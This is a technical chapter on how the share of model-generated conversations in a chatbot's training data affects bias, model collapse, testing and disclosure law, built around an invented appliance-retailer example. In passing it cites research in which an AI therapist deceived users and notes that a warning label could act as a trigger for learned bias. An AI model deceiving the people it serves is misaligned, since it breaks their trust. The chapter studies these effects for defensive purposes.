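After generating and filtering conversations, a team has to decide how many to use, which sets the generated share, γ, of its training set. A larger share gives the source model more influence over what the chatbot learns, but bias doesn't rise steadily with the share.

### What mixing does to a skewed dataset

Suppose that women are 40% of the engineers in the human conversations and 20% of those in the generated ones. If h and g are these two proportions, and both kinds of conversation mention engineers equally often, the proportion in the mixture is

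m = (1 − γ)h + γg

Human conversations reduce the source model's skew but don't remove it. Women are 30% of the engineers at γ = 0.5, 36% at γ = 0.2, and 39.6% at γ = 0.02.

A team can also use the formula to correct a skew in its human data. For women to make up half of the engineers in the mixed dataset, they need to be 60% of the engineers in the generated conversations at γ = 0.5, or 90% at γ = 0.2. *Beyond Privacy* (2023), a review of the uses of generated data, supports this approach in general but warns that a dataset can look fair and still produce an unfair model. At γ = 0.2, for example, 36% of the women engineers but only 4% of the men would come from generated text, so the chatbot could learn to associate women engineers with the source model's style.

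Counting conversations can understate the source model's influence. If the generated conversations are twice as long as the human ones, a share of 0.2 by number is a third of the text. The generated share can also be low overall but high on a single subject. The appliance retailer's 200 generated conversations about dangerous faults would be only about 2% of its dataset. But it would have 120 human conversations on that subject (20 real and 100 acted), so the generated share there would be 200 out of 320, or 0.63.

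How a team raises the share also matters. Adding 8,000 generated conversations to 8,000 human ones gives γ = 0.5, and so does replacing 4,000 of the human ones with generated ones. But replacement also halves the number of human examples, which could harm the chatbot even if the generated text were perfect.

### Why a trained model can exceed the skew in its data

Suppose a chatbot is trained on the mixture in which 30% of engineers are women, but only 22% of the engineers it generates are women. It has amplified the skew in its training data, although its output is slightly less skewed than the source model's text, in which 20% of engineers are women.

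In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) explain one cause using pictures of women who work in health care. Two thirds are nurses and one third are doctors, but nothing in the pictures shows which is which. A model is most accurate if it always chooses the likeliest answer, "nurse". It is then right 67% of the time, but the share labeled as nurses rises from two thirds to 100%. Answering "nurse" at random in two thirds of cases would keep the original proportions, but the model would be right only 56% of the time.

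A chatbot usually falls between these extremes, depending on its temperature setting. If it has learned the 30% proportion in its data exactly, a temperature of about 0.67 lowers that proportion to 22% in its output. In that case, the amplification happens when the chatbot writes, and raising the temperature would undo it.

A second cause is the text the model learned from before fine-tuning. If that text mostly described engineers as men, a few thousand conversations may not outweigh it. The result then depends on the human data, the generated data and what the model learned earlier, but the mixing formula includes only the first two.

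### Tests with shares from 0 to 50%

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on datasets in which the same model had generated 0, 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the examples. To study gender, they used 3,600 short biographies of people in six professions, half of them men and half women. To study culture, they used 2,833 examples from international surveys about values. They then tested the models on ten tasks, including naming a person's profession, recommending a salary, choosing whom to hire and detecting hate speech.

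Six kinds of prompt introduced bias into the generated text. They identified a person by gender or culture alone, by a combination of traits including age, or only by a name, and each version had one form about a single person and another comparing two people. In the biography version of the comparison, the two worked at the same place and the model had to write about "the outstanding one". A seventh, neutral prompt for the gender tests was a request for a 100-word biography of, say, a nurse. Most of the generated data therefore came from prompts meant to bring out bias, which few developers would use.

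The model became better at recognising men's professions and worse at recognising women's at every share of generated data and with every kind of prompt. Prompts that compared two people did the most damage. The salaries it recommended rose for both sexes, but rose more for men with every kind of prompt except comparisons between two names. When it chose one of eight equally qualified candidates, it picked those with Spanish names more often than before and those with Arabic names less often.

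The neutral prompt also did harm, and it produced the widest disparities in the hiring task. With this prompt, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men in five of the six professions, including software engineer and professor. Even so, the trained model became less accurate on women's biographies, which suggests that the number of women in a dataset is a poor guide to how the trained model will treat them.

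In the tests on culture, generated shares of 10 and 20% generally improved the detection of spam, vulgar language, offensive language and hate speech. For tasks more closely related to prejudice, such as detecting misogyny, homophobia or insults, scores dropped even at small shares and kept falling as the share grew. Extra text may improve a model's general skill at a task while distorting how it represents particular groups, and a team that checks only overall accuracy could miss the distortion.

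These results show that a small generated share can matter, but they don't establish a safe limit. The biography set appears to have stayed at 3,600 examples, so raising the generated share also reduced the number of human biographies, which may account for some of the harm. The hiring test used only 60 choices per profession. The model was trained on text it had generated itself, and Li and colleagues left tests of text from other models for later work.

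The direction of the bias depends on the model, so a team can't tell from the generated share alone which customers will be worse off. Li and colleagues repeated the gender experiment with GPT-4o-mini on 89,600 biographies, replacing half of them with generated ones. Recommended salaries fell for men and rose for women, and the model chose men less often. The researchers suggest that the model's earlier fairness training made it favour women and that the generated text strengthened this tendency. Four Qwen models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, favoured men as Llama had, and the larger ones were no fairer. A DeepSeek model built on Qwen favoured women.

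### Remedies during training

Li and colleagues also tried three ways of keeping the share while reducing its effect on bias.

The first puts a warning before each generated example that the text may contain bias. This worked best for recognising professions, helped somewhat with salaries and did little for hiring. It was less effective with a generated share of 5% and explicit comparisons between a man and a woman, and the researchers suspect that a warning can draw the model's attention to the contrast. The warning might also become a trigger for the bias, as instructions did in Dubiński and colleagues' work, so a team that uses one should test the chatbot with similar wording in the prompt.

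The second remedy masks words that identify a group, for example by replacing "Arabic" with a placeholder and "he" and "she" with "they". Masking helped most at a 5% share on the cultural tests and was the weakest of the three on gender. It has the same limit as changing the names in SODA. In GPT-4o-mini, masking brought men's salaries and hiring rates back up, but a gap between men and women remained. Masking also suits dialogue poorly because it can remove information the agent needs, as when a customer writes "my wife is deaf and can't hear the alarm".

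The third adds a term to the training loss:

L_align = (E_human[φ(x, y)] − E_generated[φ(x, y)])²

Here φ(x, y) is the list of numbers the model uses internally to represent an example, and E is the average over all the human or all the generated examples. The term is large when the two averages are far apart, so training pushes the model to represent both kinds of text alike. This was the best remedy for hiring and salaries, mainly when the generated share was small. At a 50% share, the model was still slightly worse on some kinds of bias than one trained without generated text. The averages can also match when the generated text is unlike the human text, for example if half the generated customers are far too polite and half far too rude.

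None of the three repairs worked everywhere, and their overall benefits were only narrowly statistically significant (p-values between 0.02 and 0.05). Giving the source model better instructions about who appears in the conversations is easier than any of them, and a team can check the result before training.

### Five rounds of training on a model's own biographies

Proskurina and colleagues ran their biography experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and 27,752 biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. Their fairness score comes from a test in which the model reads a biography and chooses between two related professions. If r_c is the proportion of correct answers for people in profession c, the score is

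gap = √[ (1/28) Σ_c (r_c,men − r_c,women)² ]

A score of 0 means that the model recognises men and women equally well in every profession. Squaring gives large differences extra weight.

The researchers first trained the model on the human biographies, then had it write its own in one of two ways. In the seeded version, it continued the first 30 tokens of a human biography, so about 52% of the text was generated. In the few-shot version, it saw three human biographies as examples and wrote a new one. The researchers then either kept training the same model or trained a fresh copy on the generated biographies, and repeated this for five rounds. As a control, they kept training the model on human biographies.

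| Training text | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded, same model throughout | 13.18 | 15.84 | 15.37 | 15.90 | 20.37 | 19.38 |
| Few-shot, same model throughout | 13.18 | 16.36 | 18.82 | 15.64 | 13.93 | 13.45 |
| Seeded, fresh copy each round | 13.18 | 17.51 | 17.40 | 14.15 | 18.34 | 17.92 |
| Few-shot, fresh copy each round | 13.18 | 16.39 | 16.44 | 18.15 | 19.66 | 18.90 |
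| Human biographies only | 13.18 | 12.57 | 11.31 | 12.44 | 12.57 | not run |

Every score after training on generated text is higher than every control score, which is good evidence that the generated text widened the gap. Scores differ by three or four points between neighbouring rounds, so small differences between the methods mean little.

The first round matters most to a team that trains once, and it raised the gap to between 15.84 and 17.51. The seeded biographies were about half generated, but they increased bias no less than the fully generated ones. The two methods differ in other ways, but there is no reason here to expect that halving the generated text would halve the bias.

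Much of the score comes from a few professions. In the first run, attorneys, nurses and pastors account for 57% of the final sum of squares. For each attorney, the model had to choose between "attorney" and "paralegal". Its accuracy was 20 points higher for men than for women at the start and 49 points higher after five rounds, so it was mislabelling many more of the women as paralegals. For nurses, the alternative was "physician", and the gap in favour of women grew from 9 points to 43. The gap for pastors was more than 40 points from the start and barely changed.

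The fall to 13.45 in the second run is not a recovery, because accuracy had dropped from 80% to 72% on a test where guessing gives 50%. The gap for attorneys shrank from 44 points in the second round to 0.2 in the fifth, while the gap for nurses stayed near 29. A model that gives everyone the same answer has no gap, so a smaller gap with lower accuracy may only mean that the model distinguishes less.

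Results on CrowS-Pairs fit the claim of growing bias less well. This benchmark uses pairs of nearly identical sentences, one of them stereotyped, and records which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. In the first run, the model assigned the stereotyped sentence a higher probability in 57.8% of pairs at the start, 61.3% after one round and 55.6% after five. However, SoFA, another stereotype score, doubled over the same period.

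Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness declines before general ability does. Part of their evidence is that perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, improved from 16.07 to 10.55. But they measured it on each round's own training text, which may have become more predictable. A broad exam called MMLU is a better measure. The model's MMLU score fell from 42.1 at the start to 33.8 at the fourth round, so general ability had already dropped when the largest jump in bias came. The control model's score fell almost as far, to 34.6, after the same amount of training on human text. Repeated training therefore explains most of the lost ability, but the gender gap widened only with generated text.

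### Model collapse and the reply to it

Repeated training on generated text can also ruin a model in general, which is called model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages. The model first loses information about rare kinds of text, then its output becomes uniform and bears little resemblance to the original data.

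Chance alone can cause the first stage. If one conversation in 200 is about a dangerous fault, a model that reproduces that proportion perfectly still has a 37% chance of writing none in a set of 200. A model trained only on such a set would have no examples to learn from, and neither would later models trained on its output. Imperfect learning adds further errors in each round. Shumailov and colleagues point out that rare events often concern marginalised groups, so losing them harms fairness as well as quality.

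In their experiment, the researchers trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate replacements for them, and trained the next copy on those replacements. When given a passage about medieval church towers to continue, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the human text in every round, the decline was minor, although these models were also trained for twice as long. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable text. By Taori and Hashimoto's reasoning, this would make rare material disappear faster than random sampling would.

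Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that developers don't normally discard their old data. They trained a series of small language models on children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous ones, the error on unseen stories rose every round. When new stories were added to the original ones and all the earlier generated ones, the error stayed level or fell. Dataset size explained only part of this difference, because the error still rose, though more slowly, with entirely generated datasets of the same growing size. The "real" stories were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the original data rather than of human writing in particular.

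Their mathematics, which covers simple linear models, explains the difference. When new data replace the old, every round adds the same amount of error, so after n rounds the total is proportional to n. When data accumulate, the newest text is only 1/i of the dataset in round i, and the error it adds is proportional to 1/i². The total then has a limit:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

The generated share, γ, does not prevent this result. After four rounds of additions, each as large as the original dataset, γ is 0.8, and it keeps rising with further rounds.

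Later accounts differ on how fully this solves the problem. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls keeping human data the standard remedy and adds that relying on only a few generated sources makes a model more fragile. *Technohybridism* (2026) cites work in which quality or diversity declined unless each round included enough fresh human data. The review *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* describes collapse as a danger even for large models and very small generated shares.

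Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that keeps growing, so a model that gets somewhat worse and then stabilises has not collapsed by their definition. Someone who compares that model with one trained only on human data could still call the loss a collapse. The retailer plans a single round of training, so its chatbot won't collapse in the first sense, but it could well lose rare material.

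### Whether keeping human data also limits bias

The reply by Gerstgrasser and colleagues concerns average error, which can stay low while a model gets much worse on text about a small group. If 1% of the text is about that group, the average will hardly change. Their experiment with pictures of faces hints at this problem. The generated faces still varied by gender but no longer had glasses or accessories, even when the original photographs stayed in the dataset.

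Taori and Hashimoto address bias directly. Suppose that a model can exceed the bias of its training data by at most δ in one round, and that every round adds new data with a generated share of γ. Let a be the amount by which the dataset's bias exceeds that of the human data. The new human examples have no excess bias, and the new generated ones have at most a + δ, so the dataset stops getting worse when

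a = γ(a + δ)

Solving for a gives γδ/(1 − γ). The trained model adds its own δ, which brings its total excess to

δ / (1 − γ)

In the engineer example, δ is 8 points, the difference between 30% and 22%. If the developer kept adding the chatbot's own text, the excess could reach 10 points at γ = 0.2, 16 at γ = 0.5 and 40 at γ = 0.8. Fresh human data limits the bias, but the limit is too high to offer much protection when the generated share is large. This holds if δ doesn't grow and people, rather than the model, supply the situations.

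An experiment with pictures shows that δ can matter more than the share. For the activities it used, about 70% of the people in the human-labelled pictures were women. The first model, trained on human labels alone, labelled 90% of the people in such pictures as women. After 16 rounds of feedback, this rose to 97% when models had labelled 80% of the new pictures and 95% when they had labelled half. The lower share made little difference because the first model had already produced most of the bias. With a more accurate model and pictures of animals, the skew grew by less than one percentage point in 90 rounds at either share.

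Feedback can also make text less toxic. Taori and Hashimoto had GPT-2, an early language model, complete sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, where 23% of the human completions were toxic. The first model's completions were toxic 14.5% of the time. After 13 rounds with 80% generated text, the rate was still 14.5% with random sampling but had fallen to 11.5% with beam search. However, beam search also raised the number of quotation marks per completion, a sign of repetitive text, from 2.5 to 5.7, while random sampling raised it from 0.4 to 0.6. A team that generates conversations over several rounds should therefore sample at random.

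Li and colleagues provide the closest test of whether fresh human data protects against social bias. In each round, they mixed newly drawn human biographies with an equal amount of text generated from the neutral prompt. Bias still grew. Recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women, candidates with Arabic names became less likely to get the job, and accuracy eventually declined for men too. This is consistent with the ceiling, which allows bias to grow for several rounds before it levels off, but it shows that a half-human dataset can avoid collapse and still produce an increasingly unfair model.

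### How far results on biographies apply to dialogue

Biographies are an unusually direct test of gender bias. Nearly every one contains both a profession and words such as "he" or "her", and the model's task is to match the text to a profession. In a conversation about a broken freezer, the customer's gender may never come up. If a developer trains only on the agent's replies, a skewed set of customers matters less than a difference in how the agent treats them. For both reasons, the effect on biographies probably overstates the bias a help-desk chatbot would learn from the same share of generated text.

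Other features of dialogue could make bias worse. An agent can be slightly less helpful in every turn without any single reply looking biased. A chatbot's early suspicion can also change how the customer answers, which then seems to justify more suspicion. Tests in which a model gives one answer about one biography can't detect either pattern. One of the tests by Li and colleagues, CDial-Bias, consists of Chinese dialogues, but the model only had to detect bias in them, not take part.

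The experiment by Hu and colleagues with an AI therapist is closer to the retailer's case. It can't be used to find a value for γ, because it measured deception instead of social bias and all the conversations were generated. But deception didn't rise steadily with the proportion of users who had harmful wishes, which suggests that for dialogue, as for the biographies, there is no simple curve from which to read γ.

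Some findings don't depend on the subject of the text, so they should carry over. Choosing a model's most likely answer exaggerates a majority in any kind of text, and the model's earlier training affects which group loses out. The exact percentages at which bias appeared are much less likely to carry over.

### Choosing the share for the appliance retailer

The retailer should choose the generated share separately for each subject. The share stays at 0 for deliveries and returns. For dangerous faults, the team has the 120 human conversations and up to 200 generated ones.

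Before training, the team can apply the mixing formula to anything it is worried about. Suppose that women are half of the customers in the 120 human conversations about dangerous faults and 80% in the 200 generated ones. Adding all 200 would make women 69% of the customers who report dangerous faults. The proportion of women in the whole dataset would rise by less than one percentage point, so the team would miss the change if it checked only the total. The team can fix this by specifying the customers' gender in the prompts and generating the conversations again.

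The team can then train four chatbots, each on all the human conversations plus 0, 40, 120 or 200 generated ones. The chatbot with no generated conversations should train for as many steps as the others, since extra training can change a model by itself. Training each version three times with different random seeds shows how much the results vary by chance. This takes twelve runs, which is feasible with a small model.

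Each version should get the same test messages, including pairs that differ only in the customer's gender. The team might count how often a reply asks for all the details an engineer needs, and how much more often it tells women than men to ask someone else in the household. The results could look like this invented example:

| Generated conversations | Share within the subject | Replies that ask for all details | Gap between women and men |
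|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 78% | 2 points |
| 40 | 0.25 | 86% | 2 points |
| 120 | 0.50 | 91% | 3 points |
| 200 | 0.63 | 92% | 7 points |

Before seeing the results, the team should decide how much wider the gap can be than in the first version. If the limit is 2 points, it would choose 120 conversations. The last 80 add almost nothing useful and more than double the gap. If even 40 conversations exceeded the limit, the team should improve the generated text or leave it out rather than try a smaller share, since Li and colleagues found harm at 5%.

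The team can also lower the generated share without deleting any conversations by training the chatbot on each human conversation more often. If the team uses the 120 human conversations twice and the 200 generated ones once, the effective share is 200 out of 440, or 0.45. This works only with a few repetitions, because many would lead the chatbot to memorise the human conversations.

The retailer should reconsider the generated share when it updates its chatbot. By then, the chatbot will have written the replies in many of the newest conversations, which count as generated even though the customers are real. If these conversations make up 80% of the new data each year, the added bias can grow to at most five times what a single round can add. The retailer should therefore record who wrote each reply, keep the original 8,000 conversations in every later training set, and continue collecting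 conversations that its human agents handle.

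## Testing the trained model and documenting the data

A chatbot trained on a clean dataset can still be unsafe, because hidden traits, amplification and the model's earlier training can cause problems that a filter can't remove. A team therefore has to test the finished chatbot, preferably in a way that reveals the cause of any problem.

### Comparing three models to find the cause

Suppose a team trains three copies of the same starting model on 6,000 conversations each. The human-only model gets 6,000 human conversations. The unfiltered model gets 4,000 of these plus 2,000 generated conversations drawn at random before filtering. The filtered model gets the same 4,000 plus 2,000 generated conversations that passed the filter. The team then sends all three the same test messages and counts the harmful replies. These invented results illustrate what different patterns would suggest:

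| Human-only model | Unfiltered model | Filtered model | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 1% | Harmful generated text, which the filter removes |
| 1% | 4% | 4% | Something in the generated text that the filter misses |
| 4% | 4% | 4% | The human conversations or the starting model |
| 1% | 1% | 4% | The filter, perhaps because it removes good examples |

Testing the starting model too would help explain the third row. If its rate is already 4%, the human conversations are probably not the cause. For the second row, people should read a sample of the text that passed the filter. If they find nothing wrong, the team can generate conversations about the same situations with a source model built on a different base and train again. A lower rate would be consistent with a hidden trait, although it could also result from the new source model writing better conversations.

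The datasets should be the same size and cover the same subjects in the same proportions. Otherwise, the model trained on filtered data might do worse only because the filter removed most of the complaints. A fourth model, trained on just the 4,000 shared human conversations for the same number of steps, would show how much worse a model does without the other 2,000.

The appliance retailer can compare its generated conversations about dangerous faults before and after its safety staff corrected them. It has no spare human conversations on the subject, so it has to train its human-only model on repeats of the ones it has, which makes the comparison with that model less reliable. No team should release its unfiltered model or leave unlawful material in the unfiltered data.

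### Changing only the name or dialect

To test for unequal treatment, a team can send the chatbot the same message twice with one detail changed. The retailer might send "My fridge gives me a shock when I touch the door" from Fatima and from Emily, and count how often the replies to each include the instruction to cut the power. Most chatbots vary their replies even when the message is identical, so the team should also send Emily's message twice to measure this variation.

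Dialect needs its own test, again with messages from people who speak it. The team should count unhelpful replies as well as harmful ones, because a chatbot that refuses every message mentioning a mosque gives no harmful replies to Muslim customers but doesn't help them either.

In a longer conversation, the two versions soon diverge because the customer's second message depends on the chatbot's first reply. A customer simulator can continue both versions, but it may write differently as Fatima than as Emily. To prevent this, the team can give it a placeholder instead of a name and have a program insert the name before the chatbot sees the message.

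Some differences appear only when the customer objects. *Evaluating Bias in Spoken Dialogue LLMs for Real-World Decisions and Recommendations* (2025) tested this with voices of different ages and genders. In the selected cases, the models had first given every speaker the same negative answer. The speakers then argued for another option over four more turns. The models changed their answers most often for older men and least often for young women. The retailer could run a similar test in writing, with customers who object after the chatbot refuses a refund.

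### Testing long conversations

*DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models for bias in conversations of up to ten turns. It started from 240 stereotypes, such as "women are emotional", with 40 each for age, appearance, disability, gender, race and religion. GPT-4o-mini played a user who steered the conversation toward the stereotype without stating it, and wrote each new question in response to the model's last reply. It also judged whether each reply expressed or supported the stereotype.

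When the researchers asked about the stereotypes directly, 3.3% of Gemma 3's replies, 4.2% of Llama 3.1's and 12.9% of Qwen3's were biased. In five-turn conversations, between 18% and 20% of each model's dialogues contained at least one biased reply. Another 8 to 11% of dialogues, depending on the model, had their first biased reply between the sixth and tenth turns, which a five-turn test would have missed.

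The share of biased replies rose and fell from turn to turn instead of climbing steadily, so longer conversations mostly gave the models more chances to produce a biased reply. In 5 to 10% of dialogues, bias disappeared and later returned. An unbiased reply after a biased one is therefore weak evidence that the problem has passed.

Hida and colleagues also ran FairMT-Bench, an older test whose user messages are written in advance. One part introduces false claims about a group early in the conversation, and five of the six models then gave biased replies in 84 to 98% of dialogues. But the scripted conversations made less sense because the user's messages didn't respond to the model's answers, and the models refused far more often. Llama 3.1 refused at least once in 63% of the scripted conversations, compared with 1% of those in which the user responded to its answers. The models also ranked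 differently on the two tests, so a chatbot that does well on a scripted test may do worse when the user responds to what it says.

The researchers then applied ShieldGemma to the finished dialogues and cut each one off at the first flagged message. ShieldGemma missed some biased replies, so the finished chatbot still needs this kind of test even with a guard model added.

These percentages are weak evidence about ordinary conversations, since every simulated user was steering the conversation toward a stereotype. Each model's percentage for a category comes from only 40 dialogues, so a single dialogue changes it by 2.5 points, and the researchers ran the test only once.

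### Trials with people from the groups concerned

A team can't learn from simulated customers whether a reply feels condescending. In the study by Suh and colleagues, people also saw no improvement in one assistant that language models had scored as better. The retailer should invite people from the groups it is worried about, such as deaf customers or people who write English as a second language. Each person could role-play several customer problems with two versions of the chatbot, without knowing which is which, and mark any unhelpful or disrespectful replies.

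A small trial can find problems but can't measure how common they are. If a problem affects one in ten members of a group, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 30 participants from that group will encounter it. But 30 people are too few to show that one version causes it less often than the other. The team should also ask participants to explain their votes, since members of a group often disagree.

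The retailer should warn participants that they may see offensive replies, let them stop if they want to, and pay them for their time. It can test the chatbot with acted emergencies, with a safety specialist ready to correct dangerous advice, but nobody should test it with a real gas leak.

### How many conversations a test needs

Finding no harmful replies doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If a chatbot gives a harmful reply in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

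p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a test of 300 conversations finds no harmful replies, the true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, if 100,000 customers used the chatbot each year, about 1,000 of them could receive a harmful reply.

Comparing two models takes many more conversations. Teams usually accept a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). If the two models' true rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of conversations needed for each model is about

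n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Rates to tell apart | Conversations per model |
|---|---|
| 1% and 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% and 4% | 420 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 |

To distinguish a 1% rate from a 2% rate in each of two customer groups, the team needs 2,300 conversations per group for each model. For three models, that is 13,800 conversations, which would take 230 hours to read at one minute each. A team that doesn't have that much time should look only for larger differences and report the smallest difference its test could have detected.

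Testing with pairs of messages that differ only in the name can reduce the number of messages needed. Suppose that the chatbot omits the instruction to cut the power in 7% of its replies to Fatima and 5% of its replies to Emily, and that in 4% of pairs it omits the instruction for both because the message is confusing. Detecting the difference takes about 2,200 messages per name if the two names are tested with unrelated messages, but only about 780 per name if the messages are paired.

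The formulas assume that conversations are independent. Ten replies in the same conversation are not, and neither are ten slight rewordings of one message. If the results within a conversation have a correlation of ρ, m replies from each of k conversations are worth about

km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent replies. With a correlation of 0.2, 3,000 replies from 300 conversations are worth only about 1,070. The safest approach is to count each conversation once, as harmful or not.

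A larger test also can't replace training each version several times. If the team compares 20 groups at the 5% level, it should expect about one false alarm even if the chatbot is fair. It should therefore repeat the test with new messages before acting on a single surprising result.

### When the judge resembles the source model

Reading thousands of conversations takes a long time, so teams often have a language model judge the replies. This is risky if the judge is the source model or a close relative of it. If the source model would rate a patronising reply as acceptable, it probably wrote such replies into the training data, and a similar judge may accept them too. The judge may also give the trained model's replies higher scores because they share the judge's style, as Claude 2.1 may have done when it judged the model trained on its UNIWIZ conversations.

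Suppose that a judge catches a share c of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones. The rate it reports for a model with a true rate of p is

cp + f(1 − p)

If c and f are the same for both models, the judge multiplies the difference between them by c − f, which shrinks it but still ranks the models correctly on average. If the judge resembles the source model, however, c may be lower for the models trained on generated text. Suppose the true rate of harmful replies is 2% for the human-only model and 3% for the filtered model. With no false alarms, a judge that catches 90% of the human-only model's harmful replies but 50% of the filtered model's would report 1.8% and 1.5%, and the team would choose the more harmful model.

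Even an unrelated judge can be unreliable on bias. *Identifying High-Confidence Social Biases in LLMs for Trustworthy Conversational Tutoring Agents* (Arronte Alvarez and Fincham, 2026) tested whether models could recognise stereotypes in conversations between an AI tutor and students learning English. The study started with 1,844 real conversations of at least 12 turns from a language-learning platform. DeepSeek-V3.1 then rewrote each one, adding a single turn based on StereoSet, a collection of stereotypes. Two experts discarded the faulty rewrites, leaving 1,727 conversations, of which 610 contained a stereotype, 554 contained the opposite of one and 563 were neutral.

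GPT-5.1 classified 49.7% of the conversations correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 54.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 54.9%. Guessing would have been right about a third of the time. On sentences taken directly from StereoSet, Claude and Gemini did better, at about 67%, but GPT-5.1 barely improved. The models' average reported confidence was between 90 and 94 out of 100 when they were wrong, about the same as when they were right. When asked to reconsider, they changed only 0.1% of their answers. A team therefore can't find a judge's mistakes by asking for its confidence or by asking it to reconsider.

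Claude found 55.7% of the stereotypes. Based on the published scores, it also wrongly flagged about 21% of the other conversations. With those error rates, a true difference of 1 percentage point in how often two chatbots stereotype would be measured as about a third of a point. Claude would probably wrongly flag fewer ordinary conversations, because many of the harmless ones in the test deliberately reversed a stereotype. The study tested whether models detect planted stereotypes, not whether they produce stereotypes as tutors.

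A judge's accuracy can also depend on where in a conversation the relevant reply appears. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports large position effects when models assess the safety of spoken dialogues of three to ten turns. A team that tests long conversations should check its judge on both early and late replies.

Hida and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as their judge and avoided the most obvious conflict of interest by leaving it out of the models they tested. Three of the researchers also labelled 125 replies from 25 dialogues by hand. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the judge's agreement with their majority label was 0.70, almost as high as the researchers' agreement with one another, which was 0.76.

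The retailer should choose a judge from a different developer than its source model, hide which chatbot wrote each reply, and have people label a random sample from every chatbot. It should calculate the judge's error rates separately for each chatbot, because an overall average would hide a preference for one. To check for dangerous faults, the safety staff should read every reply that the team uses to decide on a release.

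### What a dataset record should contain

A dataset record lets someone who didn't build the dataset judge whether it suits a new purpose, and helps the team trace a problem it discovers later. These entries, with some invented details, show what the retailer might write if it used 120 generated conversations:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source model and version | Exact name, release and base model, dates of use, temperature |
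| Prompts | Full text of every prompt, with a number that links it to its conversations |
| Personas | Drawn by a program in the proportions of the retailer's customers; disability mentioned only where it affects safety |
| Generated share | 0.015 overall (120 of 8,200); 0.50 for dangerous faults; 0 for deliveries and returns |
| Filters and thresholds | Guard model and version, wording of the policy, threshold of 0.6 for each reply, then a full reading by safety staff |
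| What was removed | 31 of 151 generated conversations, including 19 for wrong safety advice; results of the checks by group |
| Known gaps | No customers writing in Spanish, few who refuse to leave the house |
| Consent for human logs | What customers and agents were told, whether it covered training, how someone can withdraw |

The team should also keep the removed conversations, except unlawful material, for as long as its privacy rules allow, so that it can recheck the filter.

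Consent covers particular uses. A customer who agreed to a recording "for quality purposes" may not have agreed to have the conversation used to train a chatbot or sent to the source model's provider. If a customer withdraws consent, the team should be able to find generated conversations that continue or reword that customer's messages.

### Disclosure law in December 2026

California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train a generative AI system (AGORA, *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*). The requirement has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since 2022 that Californians can use, free or paid. It applies to anyone who builds such a system for the public or substantially modifies one, including through fine-tuning that materially changes how it performs. The law has no exemption for small companies (Popular AI, 2026, *Can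 California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The retailer is probably covered if Californians can use its chatbot.

The summary has twelve items, such as where the datasets came from, whether they include personal information and how the developer cleaned them. The twelfth is whether the developer used synthetic data generation. The developer may choose to explain why, but doesn't have to name the model that generated the data or state what share of the data is synthetic. A 2025 amendment, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, left the twelve items unchanged.

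The law defines synthetic data generation as using "seed data" to make artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. Rewriting or continuing the retailer's logs fits this definition. A conversation generated from an instruction alone may not, because it has no obvious seed data, but disclosing it would still be safer.

Developers can comply with California Civil Code Section 3111 while giving very little detail. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* has one short sentence about synthetic data, which confirms that the company uses it. The law firm Goodwin (2026) found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic identified specific datasets.

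xAI, the developer of Grok, is challenging the law. It argues that California is forcing it to speak and to reveal trade secrets. California replies that the summaries are factual and help people judge where a system's biases might come from. A federal judge refused to block the law on 4 March 2026, and an appeals court heard the case on 18 November. According to Popular AI, the court had not published a decision by 28 November, so developers still have to comply.

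The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The template is more specific about generated data than California's law. Providers must state whether they created such data for training or had someone else create it, and name any general-purpose models on the market that were used to generate it. They must also describe any other models used for this purpose, including their own unreleased ones. Using a model only to clean or label data doesn't count. Generated datasets that anyone can download, such as SODA, belong in the section on public datasets.

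The form doesn't require the exact mix of data, so a reader can learn which model produced the generated text but not how much of the training set that text makes up. It also doesn't require prompts, personas or filter thresholds, although providers should describe how they removed illegal content.

The rule also covers open models. It has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older ones have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

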